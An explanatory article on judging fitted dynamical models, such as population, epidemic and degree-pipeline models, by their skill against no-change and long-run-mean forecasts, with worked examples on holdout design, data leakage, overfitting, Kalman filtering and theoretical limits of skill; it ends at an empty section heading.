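# Testing fitted dynamical models against a no-change forecast

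## What the test compares

A dynamical model is a set of equations for how a system changes over time. Ecologists write them for animal populations, and epidemiologists write them for disease outbreaks. The modeller usually chooses values for the model's parameters, such as a birth rate or an infection rate, so that its output follows past observations. People then use this fitted model to forecast.

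A model can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. To check for this, the modeller can fit the model without the last few observations, use it to forecast them, and compare its errors with those of a much cruder forecast that nothing will change. Meteorologists have long judged forecasts this way, and by 1951 economists were doing the same with systems of equations for whole economies.

### Fitting equations to a record

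The usual small example is logistic growth, which describes a single population whose growth slows as it fills its surroundings:

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = r\,n\left(1-\frac{n}{K}\right)$$

The left side is the speed at which the population size *n* changes. The growth rate *r* sets how fast a small population multiplies, and the carrying capacity *K* is the size at which growth stops. While *n* is far below *K*, the bracket is close to one and the population grows almost exponentially. When *n* reaches half of *K*, growth per head has fallen to half of *r*. Once *r*, *K* and the starting size have values, the equation gives the whole curve, including future sizes. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (Karami, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly more general form for epidemics, in which *n* counts the cases so far, *K* is the final size of the epidemic, and the first *n* carries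 an exponent *p*. When *p* is one, that form is the same as the equation above.

Nobody can observe *r* or *K* directly. Calibration, which is another word for fitting, means choosing the values that bring the curve closest to the data, and the common measure of closeness is the sum of squared deviations:

$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(y_t-n(t)\bigr)^2$$

Here *y<sub>t</sub>* is the observation at time *t* and *n(t)* is the model's value for the same time. A computer tries some parameter values, solves the equation, adds up the squared differences between the two, and moves to values that give a smaller sum until it finds no further improvement. Simpson and Baker (2024) derive a statistical interpretation of least squares in *Parameter identifiability, parameter estimation and model prediction for differential equation models*. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed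 with constant spread, the parameters with the smallest sum are also the ones that make the observed data most probable.

Simpson and Baker's first exercise happens to show that a model can fit the data well even when one of its parameters is wrong. An object leaves an oven at 180 °C and cools towards room temperature. Simpson and Baker generated eleven noisy readings over 100 minutes, with the room set at 20 °C, but the best fit puts the room at 25.4 °C. The fitted curve still runs close to the readings because the error is small compared with the noise, which has a standard deviation of 8 °C. A forecast for the following hour, however, would be about five degrees too warm.

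The data in that exercise determine one best pair of values, but often very different parameter values fit the same data equally well. This is called non-identifiability. For cells growing in a dish, adding a constant death rate to the logistic model is enough to cause it. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) points out that the usual logistic equation omits the death rate because the growth term can absorb it. For example, a growth rate of 0.5, a death rate of 0.1 and a carrying capacity of 100 give exactly the same curve as 0.8, 0.4 and 160. In both cases, net growth is 0.4 at low density and the population levels off at 80 cells, so even perfect counts could not distinguish the two sets of values.

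That ambiguity is harmless when forecasting the undisturbed dish, but it matters when predicting the effect of a drug that doubles the death rate. Under the first set of values the cells would settle at 60, and under the second they would dwindle towards zero.

More often, the equations would allow a unique answer, but the data series is too short or too noisy to determine it. *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability* (2025) describes a logistic-type model with an extra exponent for the shape of the curve. The exponent and the growth rate depend so strongly on each other that they are hard to estimate separately from the data. The carrying capacity *K* is also hard to estimate early in an outbreak. While *n* is far below *K*, the bracket is near one whatever *K* is, so the first weeks of data contain little information about *K*, which determines where the curve will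 bend. Karami and colleagues found in simulations that parameter uncertainty generally shrinks as the fitting window lengthens. Until it does, curves that match at every past observation can diverge soon after the data end.

### One forecast and two errors

Since the modeller chose the parameters using the past data, agreement with those data is weak evidence about the future. Milton Friedman wrote, in a comment printed with Christ's *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947* (1951), that a good fit tests "primarily" the "skill and patience of the analyst". Better evidence comes from a held-out point, an observation that the modeller leaves out of the fitting and uses only to check a forecast. The forecast origin is the last time step from which the forecaster may use data, and the horizon is the number of time steps from the origin to the point being forecast. If an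 ecologist has 20 yearly counts and fits the model to the first 18, the origin is year 18, and years 19 and 20 are held-out points at horizons of one and two.

The no-change forecast for any horizon is the value at the origin:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h\,|\,t} = y_t$$

The hat marks a forecast, *t* is the origin and *h* is the horizon. Meteorologists call the no-change forecast persistence, and forecasters in other fields call it the naive or random-walk forecast. It is a baseline, meaning a simple forecast to compare a model against. Another baseline is the long-run mean forecast, which meteorologists call climatology. It predicts that the value will equal its historical average.

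Suppose the last observed count is 118, the model forecasts 130 for the next year, and the count turns out to be 121. The model's error is 9, or about 7% of the outcome. The no-change forecast is 118, so its error is only 3, or about 2.5%. The model did worse than no change, even though a 7% error sounds good for a wild population. It correctly predicted a rise, but of 12 instead of 3. Only a forecast between 118 and 124 would have done better than no change.

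A skill score puts the two errors into one number:

$$\text{skill} = 1-\frac{\text{error of the model}}{\text{error of the baseline}}$$

A perfect forecast scores one, a tie with the baseline scores zero, and a negative score means that the model did worse. Here the score is 1 − 9/3 = −2. (A serious evaluation averages the errors over many held-out points before taking the ratio.)

If the last observed count were 90 instead, with the forecast still 130 and the outcome still 121, the model's error would still be 9, or about 7%. The no-change forecast would now miss by 31, giving the model a skill score of about 0.71, because it forecast a large rise and one occurred. Since the same 7% error is a failure in the first series and a success in this one, the percentage alone can't show whether a model has succeeded.

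Friedman made the same point about economic forecasts. A 2% error is large for a quantity that never varies by more than 3%, but small for one that usually varies by 50%. He added that the percentage depends partly on which quantity the forecaster chooses to report. If income is known and households spend about ten times what they save, a 20% error in forecasting savings is also a roughly 2% error in forecasting consumption.

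Some studies instead count a forecast as accurate if it falls within a tolerance band, a set margin around the observed value. The hit rate is the share of forecasts that fall within the band. With a band of plus or minus 25% around 121, any forecast from about 91 to 151 is a hit, so 130 and 118 in the original example score the same.

### Where the comparison comes from

Some weather is easy to forecast, so weather forecasters had reason to want a reference. A forecaster who predicts clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season will be accurate nearly every day, but people learn little from the forecast. The online guide *Forecast verification*, which meteorologists maintain, therefore distinguishes accuracy, which is the agreement between forecast and observation, from skill, which is accuracy relative to an unskilled reference such as persistence, climatology or chance.

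The Glossary of Meteorology's entry *persistence forecast* recommends persistence as a standard of comparison, especially for very short projections. Over longer periods, today's weather matters less and the seasonal average becomes the more accurate forecast. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, reports general agreement that the more accurate of the two should serve as the standard. This prevents forecasters from getting a high skill score by comparing their forecasts with the less accurate one.

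Economists adopted the no-change forecast during a dispute over large models. Lawrence Klein had built a system of equations for the United States economy from interwar data, and Andrew Marshall tested it on 1946 and 1947 against two "naive models": that next year's value will equal this year's, apart from a random disturbance, and that this year's change will repeat itself. Marshall's procedure was lenient. By Christ's account, it rejected only equations with errors more than about three times as large as the naive model's. Christ argued for comparing the errors directly, revised the equations that had done worst, and tried the new model on 1948. Its errors were larger than the no-change forecast's for about half the variables. Klein blamed Christ's data, which showed real output falling by more than 10% from 1946 to 1947, a drop he did not believe had happened.

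Dutch forecasts did better. Theil (1960), in *Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making*, examined the yearly forecasts of the Netherlands' Central Planning Bureau, which also used a system of equations. The bureau sometimes published late in the year it was forecasting, which made the task easier, so Theil also looked separately at 44 preliminary forecasts from around January. About 80% of them came closer to the outcome than "no-change extrapolation" did, and half of the rest were ties. Theil also proposed a scale for the harm that a bad forecast does to a policy-maker, with zero for a perfect forecast and one for the harm from assuming no change. One version of the statistic named after him, Theil's U, uses the same two reference points. The Economics Network warns that there are two versions and that textbooks do not always mention this. In the version called U2, values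 above one mean that the forecaster would have done better to assume no change.

### The argument for a minimum standard

Friedman regarded the naive models as a "zero point" for measuring other forecasts, not as serious ways of forecasting. He argued that a model of an economy is a theory of why the economy changes, and that without the theory, only the no-change forecast is left. If the model forecasts no better than that, it has captured none of the forces that matter for changes over the forecast horizon.

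In the logistic equation, the population stays at its starting value if the growth rate *r* is zero. A logistic forecast that starts from the last observation therefore includes the no-change forecast as a special case, and fitting the model only replaces that zero with an estimate. If the estimate makes the forecasts worse, it is hard to justify using the fitted model to forecast.

Christ thought a model that predicted only as well as the naive one might still be worth having, because it could predict the effects of a new policy. Friedman replied that the naive model also makes a policy prediction, which is that the policy will have no effect. He added that if a model fails on ordinary year-to-year changes, there is less reason to trust it on related ones. He accepted that a model might fail on one kind of change and succeed on another, but he wanted evidence of it first.

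Beating a no-change forecast is only a minimum requirement. Zarnowitz (1967), in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, called such extrapolations "innocent of economic theory" and thought the simplest of them useful for screening out poor forecasts, but not for showing that the rest were good. His own results support this view. He compared eight sets of annual forecasts of United States gross national product, mostly covering 1953 to 1963, with several extrapolations. All eight comfortably beat the no-change forecast, with typical errors about one-third to two-thirds as large. But national product was growing steadily, so a no-change forecast was bound to be too low. One of the eight sets did about 9% worse than a projection of the average past change.

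Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues (2024) applied the test to laboratory ecosystems in *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions*. They write that calibrated models should "easily" beat a null model that is "evidently false". Their argument supports requiring a model offered for its forecasts to add something to the last observation, but it does not support "easily", and later evidence qualifies the standard as a whole. A no-change forecast can be very accurate, despite its false assumption, if the system moves little in one time step. A model with roughly the right equations can lose to it when there are too few data to estimate the parameters well. In *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2026) worked with just 19 yearly figures for university enrolment. They describe the no-change forecast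 as outperforming richer models on short, noisy series of this kind, where the richer models tend to fit the noise unless credible outside information constrains them.

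## Holding out data and starting the forecast

A single run of the test uses one forecast origin and compares the model's error with that of the no-change forecast. To repeat the test, the modeller moves the origin forward, refits the parameters with the extra data, and forecasts the next point. Forecasters call this a rolling origin. Each forecast is a hindcast, a forecast of past data made as if the later data were not yet known. Fisheries scientists check their stock models in the same way.

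### One origin or several

With 20 yearly counts, a single split after year 19 gives one forecast. Moving the forecast origin from year 12 to year 19 gives eight forecasts one year ahead and seven forecasts two years ahead. The modeller should average the two horizons separately, because errors usually grow with distance. The modeller should also refit the parameters at each origin, using only the counts up to that year, because parameters fitted once to all 20 counts already reflect the outcomes they are supposed to forecast. Since 12 counts determine the parameters less well than 19 do, including early origins may make the average error larger than the error of the latest version of the model.

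Topaz, Babasola and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Model of the U.S. Mathematics Graduate Degree Pipeline*, used six origins. Official figures record how many mathematics degrees universities award each year, but not how many students are enrolled. The model therefore contains two unobserved groups, master's students and PhD students. For master's students the yearly update is

$$M(t+1) = M(t) + \rho(t)\,b(t) - \gamma(t)\,M(t)$$

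Here *M* is the number of master's students and *b* is the number of new bachelor's graduates. A share *ρ* of those graduates become master's students, and a fraction *γ* of master's students finish each year, so the model gives *γM* master's degrees a year. A similar equation covers PhD students. Fifteen parameters set the shares and fractions and let them change over the decades. Fitted to all 49 years from 1969 to 2017, the model has a typical error of 3.7%.

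For the holdout, Topaz and colleagues refitted the model to the data up to every fifth year from 1990 to 2015, and each time forecast the following year. The typical error doubled to about 7.6%. They call this "modest relative to the large secular changes in degree production", but those changes built up over nearly fifty years, and each forecast covered only one year. They report no comparison with a no-change forecast.

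The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, publishes the counts needed to make one. NCES's *Degrees in mathematics and statistics conferred by postsecondary institutions* (2017) runs to 2015–16, and NCES's *Master's degrees conferred by postsecondary institutions, by field of study* (2020) adds the master's figure for 2016–17. The error of the no-change forecast is just the change from one year to the next:

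| Last year of data | Change in master's degrees the next year | Change in PhDs the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–91 | +0.3% | +7.2% |
| 1995–96 | −4.0% | −2.1% |
| 2000–01 | +4.4% | −7.4% |
| 2005–06 | +3.3% | +4.5% |
| 2010–11 | +6.5% | +5.2% |
| 2015–16 | +7.5% | (table ends) |

Topaz and colleagues measure error as the root mean square of the differences between logarithms, which for small errors is close to a percentage. On that measure the no-change forecast scores 0.048 for master's degrees and the model 0.072. For PhDs the no-change forecast scores 0.056 over five origins and the model 0.074 over six. The model therefore did worse on both series, with skill scores of about −0.5 and −0.3. The missing PhD figure is unlikely to reverse this, since the count would have had to rise by about 14% or fall by about 12% in a single year, a bigger change than in any year since 1988–89. (These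 figures take the model's "1990" to mean the academic year 1990–91. If it means 1989–90, no change still wins.)

The table also shows how much a single split depends on luck. With 1990–91 as the only origin, the no-change forecast misses the number of master's degrees by 0.3%, and hardly any model could beat it. With 2015–16 as the only origin it misses by 7.5%, and a model that merely continued the recent growth would have won.

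### How later data leak into the fit

A holdout is fair only if no information from after the origin has influenced the forecast. Statisticians call such influence leakage. The most obvious way to cause it is random cross-validation, a standard method for observations that have no order, such as unrelated patients. The analyst hides randomly chosen observations, fits the model to the rest, and predicts the hidden ones. In a time series, most of the hidden points have known points on both sides.

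Suppose three yearly counts are 80, 95 and 113, and the analyst hides the middle one. A curve that passes halfway between the other two gives 96.5, an error of 1.5. A no-change forecast from the first count gives 80, an error of 15, so the curve gets a skill score of 0.9. But the curve used the later count of 113, which a forecaster would not have had, so the score is for filling a gap, a much easier task than forecasting.

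Splitting the series by date prevents this, but later data can still leak into the training set during preparation. Many modellers rescale a series before fitting, for instance by dividing every count by the largest one. Suppose a modeller does this before the split and then fits a logistic curve with the carrying capacity fixed at one. If the largest count falls in the held-out years, the training data might stop at 0.6, and the model will correctly forecast growth because the scaling has put the future peak into the equation. Smoothing can also leak data, though less severely, because a smoothed value is an average over neighbouring times and the last training values therefore contain a little of the first test values. Modellers can avoid both problems by computing every average, maximum and smoothed value from the training data alone, and recomputing them whenever the origin moves.

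Choosing the form of the model is also part of the fitting. Topaz and colleagues compared 18 versions of their model on all 49 years, picked the best, and then refitted that version at each of the six origins. A forecaster in 1990 would have had 22 years of data and could not have known which version would best fit the next 27. A strict test would repeat the choice at every origin. Choosing with the later data probably improved the model's forecasts, so their loss to the no-change forecast is stronger evidence against the model.

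Agencies revise their data as well. In NCES's *Earned degrees in mathematics conferred by degree-granting institutions*, an older table that ends in 1999–2000, the number of master's degrees for 1970–71 is 5,695. In the 2017 table it is 5,191, about 9% lower, and that difference is larger than the model's typical forecast error. According to the 2020 table, NCES reclassified earlier years to fit a newer list of subjects. Revisions to the last value before the origin matter most, because the no-change forecast is that value. NCES changed the 2015–16 figure for master's degrees only slightly, from 8,446 to 8,451, but statistics such as national output can change a good deal after their first release.

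Outside inputs are easy to overlook. The degree model takes the number of bachelor's degrees as given. A forecast one year ahead needs only the current year's number, because those graduates enter the following year. A forecast two years ahead would also need next year's number. If the modeller used the number NCES later recorded, the test would score a forecast that nobody could have made at the time. For a fair test, the modeller has to forecast the input too, or hold it at its last known value.

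Even the current year's figure may be published late. NCES prepared its 2017 table in November of that year, and the newest figures in it were for 2015–16. A "one-year-ahead" forecast based on that table would have been for 2016–17, which had already ended. The delay affects the no-change forecast equally, but anyone using such a model for planning would need to test it at a horizon of at least two years.

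### Close fits that forecast badly

Frank (2022), in *Optimizing differential equations to fit data and predict outcomes*, shows what happens to forecasts as models become more flexible. His data are 91 yearly abundances of hares and of the lynx that prey on them, both of which rise and fall in irregular cycles. He fitted six models to the first 61 years and ran them on through the remaining 30. Three of them have the form

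$$\frac{d\mathbf{u}}{dt} = \tanh(\mathbf{S}\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{b})$$

The list **u** holds the variables, the matrix **S** sets how strongly each one affects the others, **b** is a list of constants, and the function tanh keeps every rate of change between −1 and 1. The smallest version has two variables, hares and lynx. The two larger versions add one or two unobserved variables, which could stand for anything else that influences the animals. The versions with two, three and four variables have 6, 12 and 20 parameters. The other three models replace the right-hand side with a small neural network, which raises the parameter counts to 102, 143 and 184.

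Adding variables or parameters brought the curves closer to the data but didn't consistently improve the forecasts. Frank drew 30 sets of parameters from near each best fit and ran each set forward to see how widely the forecasts spread. The 6-parameter model fitted poorly, and its 30 forecasts agreed closely with one another but got the timing of the cycles wrong, which Frank calls underfitting. The 20-parameter model fitted the training data very well, but its forecasts scattered widely once those data ended. He reads this as overfitting and suspects the same of the two largest neural networks. The best forecasts came from the 12-parameter model and the 102-parameter network, both of which had fitted the first 61 years only moderately well.

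The number of parameters alone can't explain that ranking, since a model with 102 did better than one with 20. The unobserved variables seem to matter more. When Frank fitted the 143-parameter network to the full record, its one unobserved variable declined steadily from beginning to end. Such a variable works as a clock, letting the model treat the hares of year 10 differently from the hares of year 50, which helps it match every irregular cycle. After the last observation, the variable moves into values that no data have constrained.

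Frank used only one forecast origin. He judged the 30-year forecasts mainly by their timing and spread, and did not compare them with a no-change forecast. He also describes smoothing the whole series and subtracting its average before fitting, so some information from after year 60 probably leaked into the data used for fitting. Anyone who now picked the 12-parameter model because it did well in the last 30 years would need new data to test that choice, since those years would already have been used to select the model.

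The risk of overfitting is greatest when models have many parameters and the records are short. *Identification of dynamic models of microbial communities* (Paredes-Vázquez, Balsa-Canto and Banga, 2025) defines overfitting as fitting the noise instead of the signal. In the most common model of these communities, every species can affect itself and every other species, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of species. Ten species need 100 interaction strengths and ten growth rates. The procedure the paper recommends therefore ends with a check on held-out data, however good the fit.

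A fitted curve is also less constrained at the origin, where the forecast begins, than in the middle of the record. The fit at year 30 uses data from both sides, but at the origin only earlier data are available.

### Where the forecast starts

The no-change forecast equals the last observation. A fitted curve may not pass through that observation, because least squares keeps the errors small overall but can leave a large one at the end. Suppose the curve is at 90 at the forecast origin, while the last observed count is 110. The model predicts 5% growth over the next year, and the actual count is 114.

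When the forecast continues from the fitted curve, the model predicts 94.5 and misses by 19.5, much worse than the no-change forecast of 110, which misses by 4. But the model's predicted growth of 5% was quite close to the actual 3.6%. If the modeller restarts the model from the observation, the same 5% gives 115.5, which misses by only 1.5 and beats the no-change forecast. The two results differ because of the starting state, meaning the values of the model's variables from which the forecast runs. If a study reports only the first comparison, readers can't tell whether the model was wrong about how the population changes or only about the population's starting size.

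The degree model has this weakness. Topaz and colleagues set the size of each student group so that the model matches the observed number of degrees exactly in 1969. They don't reset the group sizes after that, so the curve need not match the latest count at any of the six origins. They could have repeated the 1969 step at each origin by dividing the latest number of degrees by the fraction of students who finish. They did not try this, but it might have narrowed the gap to the no-change forecast.

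When observations are noisy, restarting carries their errors into the forecast. Suppose the 110 was a miscount and the true population was 100. If the population then grows by 5% to 105, the restarted forecast of 115.5 is too high by 10.5, and nearly all of that error comes from the count. The no-change forecast of 110 uses the same miscount and is too high by 5. A restarted model differs from the no-change forecast only by the change it predicts, so restarting is a clean way to test that prediction, but it may not produce the best forecast.

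A compromise is to start somewhere between the curve and the observation. State-space models provide a rule for this by separating the true state from what people measure:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t$$

The function *f* is the dynamical model, *x* is the true population and *y* is the count. The process error *w* covers everything that makes the population depart from the equations, including flaws in the equations, and *v* is measurement error. When a new count arrives, the Kalman filter, a method from control engineering, corrects the model's value by part of the difference:

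$$x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{model}} + K\,(y - x^{\text{model}}), \qquad K=\frac{P}{P+R}$$

The filter moves the model's starting state part of the way toward the observed count. The fraction it moves is the weight, or gain, *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the variance of the model's error and *R* is the variance of the measurement error. (This *K* is not carrying capacity.) If the model is typically off by 10 and the count by 5, then *P* is 100, *R* is 25 and *K* is 0.8. With a starting state of 90 and a count of 110, the filter moves the starting state to 106. Growth of 5% then gives a forecast of 111.3, which is 2.7 below the outcome of 114. If the counts were typically off by 20, *K* would be only 0.2 and the forecast would be 98.7. Repeating the correction with every new observation is called data assimilation, which weather services do routinely.

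*Hybrid Modeling and Prediction of Dynamical Systems* (Hamilton, Lloyd and Flores, 2017) describes how to forecast with such a filter. The filter works through the training data one observation at a time and treats the unknown parameters as extra variables that stay constant. By the end of the training data, it has estimated the parameters and the current state. The forecaster then fixes the parameters at their estimated values and solves the equations forward from that state.

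Methods of fitting a model differ in which of these two kinds of error they allow for. Trajectory matching, described in the previous section, runs one curve through the whole record and attributes every deviation to measurement error. On that assumption, the 110 was a miscounted 90, and it makes sense to start the forecast from the curve. One-step-ahead fitting treats the counts as exact and restarts the model at every observation to predict only the next one. *Dynamics of an LPAA Model for Tribolium Growth*, a study of flour beetles over 20 weeks, fits its model this way. State-space fitting allows for both kinds of error. A modeller can also mix the approaches, for example by fitting one long curve but starting the forecast from the last count.

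Rosenbaum and Fronhofer (2023), in *Confronting population models with experimental microcosm data*, compared one-step-ahead fitting, trajectory matching and state-space models on simulated laboratory populations whose true parameters were known. Births and deaths happened at random, and each simulated experiment lasted 14 days with ten replicates. The simulated counts covered between 1% and 100% of the volume. They ran 10,000 experiments for each kind of system, from single species to predators and prey. One-step-ahead fitting did worst. Trajectory matching recovered many parameters well as long as the counts were not too noisy, and state-space models were better for predators and prey when the data were irregular or incomplete.

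Those results are about estimating parameters, and the best method for that may not give the best forecasts. They also come from populations in a constant environment. The assumption behind trajectory matching is harder to defend outdoors, where weather can shift a population away from any smooth curve.

Ignoring measurement error can also distort forecasts of risk. *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* (2025) simulated populations with noisy counts and found that estimates were systematically biased when the fitting treated the counts as exact. Fitting a state-space model largely removed the bias. But this requires separating measurement noise from real change in a single series, and a short series may not contain enough information to do that. *State-space models' dirty little secrets* (2015) reports that even simple linear state-space models can have estimation problems.

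Massoud, Huisman and colleagues (2018), in *Probing the limits of predictability*, tested both assimilation and restarting on a real food web. The data come from Baltic plankton kept in the laboratory under constant conditions and sampled twice a week, giving 794 observations over 2,656 days. The model has eight parameters and follows two predators, rotifers and copepods, and the two groups of algae and bacteria that they eat. The assimilation filter runs 100 copies of the model side by side and uses their spread to estimate the model's uncertainty.

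Assimilation helped the model follow the record. With parameters that Massoud and colleagues had estimated together with the filter, the error fell from 0.84 when the model ran freely from the first day to 0.21 when they corrected it at every observation. (The units are fourth roots of biomass, which keep the sharp peaks from dominating.) With an older set of parameters, based on the timing of the cycles, the error fell only from 0.63 to 0.56. Without corrections, the newer parameters gave a larger error than the older set and did not reproduce the population cycles, which the older set did. Parameters chosen for their performance over a few days may therefore be poor for forecasts months ahead.

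Errors have little time to grow when a model is corrected every 3.35 days, so Massoud and colleagues also measured how far ahead the model could forecast without corrections. They started it from the observed abundances at many points in the record, ran it, and noted when its error first passed a threshold. They did the same for a constant forecast equal to the starting abundances. The constant forecast stayed within the threshold longer than the model's in three of the four groups, all except copepods.

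For most of the food web, the changes the model predicted were worse than predicting no change. The model did worse despite having two advantages. It started from the same observations as the constant forecast, and its parameters came from the same record on which it was tested. The starting state can't explain the loss, because both forecasts shared it.

Massoud and colleagues estimate that the process error was two to nearly three times as large as the measurement error. The process error also tended to persist from one step to the next in the fit that used every observation, which suggests that the equations are missing something. One possible cause is the assumption that rotifers and copepods graze and die at the same rates. The populations are also chaotic, meaning that small differences in the starting state grow quickly, so even correct equations could not have forecast them far ahead.

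## How hard the no-change forecast is to beat

The no-change forecast is impossible to beat on some series, while almost any forecast can beat it on others. Whether a model beats it therefore means little until we know how much better a correct model could have done than the no-change forecast. We can find that limit with short calculations for a few simple kinds of series. The calculations use squared errors because the average squared error splits into separate parts for trend, chance and measurement error.

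### Random walks and trends

In a random walk, every value equals the previous one plus a random step. The steps have mean zero and variance *s*², and earlier steps contain no information about later ones. The no-change forecast for *h* steps ahead misses by the sum of *h* steps. Variances of independent steps add up, so its expected squared error is

$$E\bigl[(y_{t+h}-y_t)^2\bigr] = h s^2$$

where *E* stands for the average over many repetitions. A forecaster who predicts a change of *c* instead has an expected squared error of *hs*² + *c*², which is smallest when *c* is zero. Even someone who knew the exact equation of the series would forecast no change and get a skill score of zero. A fitted model will usually do slightly worse, because its estimate of the change is almost never exactly zero. (Averaging a random walk over each month makes its changes partly predictable, so monthly average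 prices are easier to forecast than end-of-month prices.)

Now suppose that the series also drifts upwards by *d* at every step. After *h* steps the drift has added *hd*, and the no-change forecast misses all of it:

$$E\bigl[(y_{t+h}-y_t)^2\bigr] = h^2d^2 + hs^2$$

A forecaster who knows the drift predicts *y<sub>t</sub>* + *hd*, and only the random part of the error is left. The skill score over no change is then

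$$1-\frac{hs^2}{h^2d^2+hs^2}=\frac{hd^2}{hd^2+s^2}$$

With a drift of 1 and a typical random step of 3, the squared error one step ahead is 10 for the no-change forecast and 9 for the correct model, a skill of 10%. Nine steps ahead, the errors are 162 and 81, a skill of 50%. The model is equally correct at both horizons, but its advantage is larger at the longer one because the drift grows in proportion to the horizon while the random steps partly cancel.

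In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift. The average of the last *n* changes estimates it with an error variance of *s*²/*n*, and a forecast *h* steps ahead multiplies that error by *h*. The expected squared error becomes *hs*² + *h*²*s*²/*n*. At any horizon, this is smaller than the no-change error only if *n* is larger than *s*²/*d*², which in the example means more than nine past changes. With four past changes, the one-step error is 11.25, against 10 for no change, so the no-change forecast is more accurate on average even though the series drifts.

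Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *Improving the expected accuracy of forecasts of future climate*, propose a compromise: keep the predicted change, but shrink it. If *V* is the variance of the estimated change, the multiplier with the smallest expected squared error is

$$k=\frac{d^2}{d^2+V}$$

With nine past changes, *V* equals *d*² and *k* is one half. The one-step error is 10 for the no-change forecast, 10 with the full estimated drift and 9.5 with half of it. But the formula contains the true change, which the forecaster doesn't know. Jewson and Hawkins substitute the estimated change and warn that this may cancel the benefit.

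Jewson and Hawkins applied the formula to climate projections for the United Kingdom from 2010 to 2100. For temperature, the average of the climate models had a smaller estimated error than the no-change forecast almost throughout. This was not true for winter rainfall, where the no-change forecast had the smaller estimated error until around 2050 under the most pessimistic of four assumptions about how strongly the models' errors are correlated. They think this is because the rainfall change is poorly estimated, and do not conclude that the models contain no information about it.

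### Series that return to an average

Many series have no trend and fluctuate around a fixed average *m* with a fixed variance *v*. Statisticians call them stationary. Let *r* be the correlation between values *h* steps apart. (This *r* is not the growth rate of the logistic equation.) A simple forecast for such a series says that a fraction *a* of the current deviation from the average will remain:

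$$\hat{y}_{t+h\,|\,t} = m + a\,(y_t-m), \qquad \text{expected squared error} = (1-2ar+a^2)\,v$$

The no-change forecast sets *a* to one, which gives an error of 2(1 − *r*)*v*. The long-run mean forecast sets *a* to zero, which gives *v*. The smallest error comes from setting *a* equal to *r*, and it is (1 − *r*²)*v*. The skill of this best forecast over no change simplifies to

$$1-\frac{1-r^2}{2(1-r)}=\frac{1-r}{2}$$

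The table gives the errors as multiples of *v*.

| Correlation *r* | No change | Long-run mean | Best fraction | Skill of best fraction over no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.19 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.51 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.96 | 40% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |

When the correlation is 0.9, the best possible forecast of this kind is only 5% better than the no-change forecast. As the correlation falls, the possible skill rises, even though the series becomes less predictable. In the last row, the current value contains no useful information, and simply predicting the average gives a skill score of 50%.

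Wind speeds show the same pattern. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (Voyant, Notton and colleagues, 2022) mainly compares simple forecasts of sunshine, but it also tests them on wind speed at Nancy in France. One step ahead, the no-change forecast had a typical error of 46% of the mean wind speed, and the forecast with *a* = *r* had 42%. Ten steps ahead, the errors were 74% and 53%. In squared errors, the skill over no change rose from 19% to 48%, close to the 50% in the last row of the table, as the correlations fell to almost zero.

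How far ahead something seems predictable also depends on the baseline. Griffies and Bryan (1995), in *North Atlantic thermohaline circulation predictability in a coupled ocean-atmosphere model*, ran a climate model repeatedly from the same ocean state with different weather. They considered the circulation predictable until the variance among the runs reached half the circulation's normal variance. In the simplest process they use to interpret the runs, this happens when *r* falls to about 0.71. The best forecast then beats the long-run mean by 50%, but beats the no-change forecast by only about 15%.

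The limit of (1 − *r*)/2 applies to forecasts that use only the last value, but a dynamical model can use more. A regular cycle that repeats every 14 steps also has a correlation of about 0.9 at one step, yet the correct equations would predict every value exactly and get a skill score of one. It takes two values to tell whether the cycle is rising or falling. Voyant and colleagues derive a forecast that adds the value from *h* steps before the origin, where *h* is the forecast horizon. They find that the added value helps only if the correlation at twice the horizon differs from *r*². For the 14-step cycle, the correlation at two steps is 0.62, while *r*² is 0.81. So if a predator–prey model barely beats no change, a high correlation alone does not show that a larger improvement was impossible. Correlations that fall off geometrically, such as 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, do show this, because the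 earlier values then add nothing.

At long horizons, a single run of a good model can be no more accurate than a no-change forecast and much less accurate than the long-run mean. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) notes that the typical error of persistence levels off at √2 times that of climatology, and that the error of a model with realistic variability should level off there too. By then the model's weather and the real weather are like two unrelated draws from the same distribution, so their squared difference averages 2*v*, twice the squared error of forecasting the long-run mean. Averaging many runs largely removes the problem, because the average moves towards the long-run mean as the runs spread apart. The paper counts a forecast as useful only if it beats both persistence and climatology.

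### Errors in the measurements

A count of animals differs from the true number by a measurement error, with variance *R* as in the Kalman filter. This error affects the no-change forecast's measured accuracy twice, through the count at the forecast origin and through the later count used as the outcome. If the true population follows a random walk whose steps have variance *s*², the expected squared error one step ahead is *s*² + 2*R*. A forecaster who knew the true population at the origin would have an expected squared error of only *s*² + *R*.

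In the extreme case where the population never changes, the no-change forecast has an error of 2*R* and the average of the last ten counts has an error of 1.1*R*, a skill of 45%. A logistic curve that ran flat through the middle of the counts would score about the same. Readers could easily credit the growth equation for this improvement over no change, even though the population has no dynamics and the improvement came from averaging the counts.

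When the true level moves, recent counts should have more weight than old ones. Exponential smoothing does this by keeping a running estimate of the level and moving it part of the way towards each new count. Suppose the steps in the true level have variance *s*² and the measurement errors have variance 2*s*². The no-change forecast then has a mean squared error of 5*s*². Exponential smoothing that moves halfway to each new count has 4*s*², the lowest that any linear forecast can achieve from the counts alone. Its skill relative to the no-change forecast is therefore 20%, although it uses no theory of why the population changes.

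### Stronger baselines

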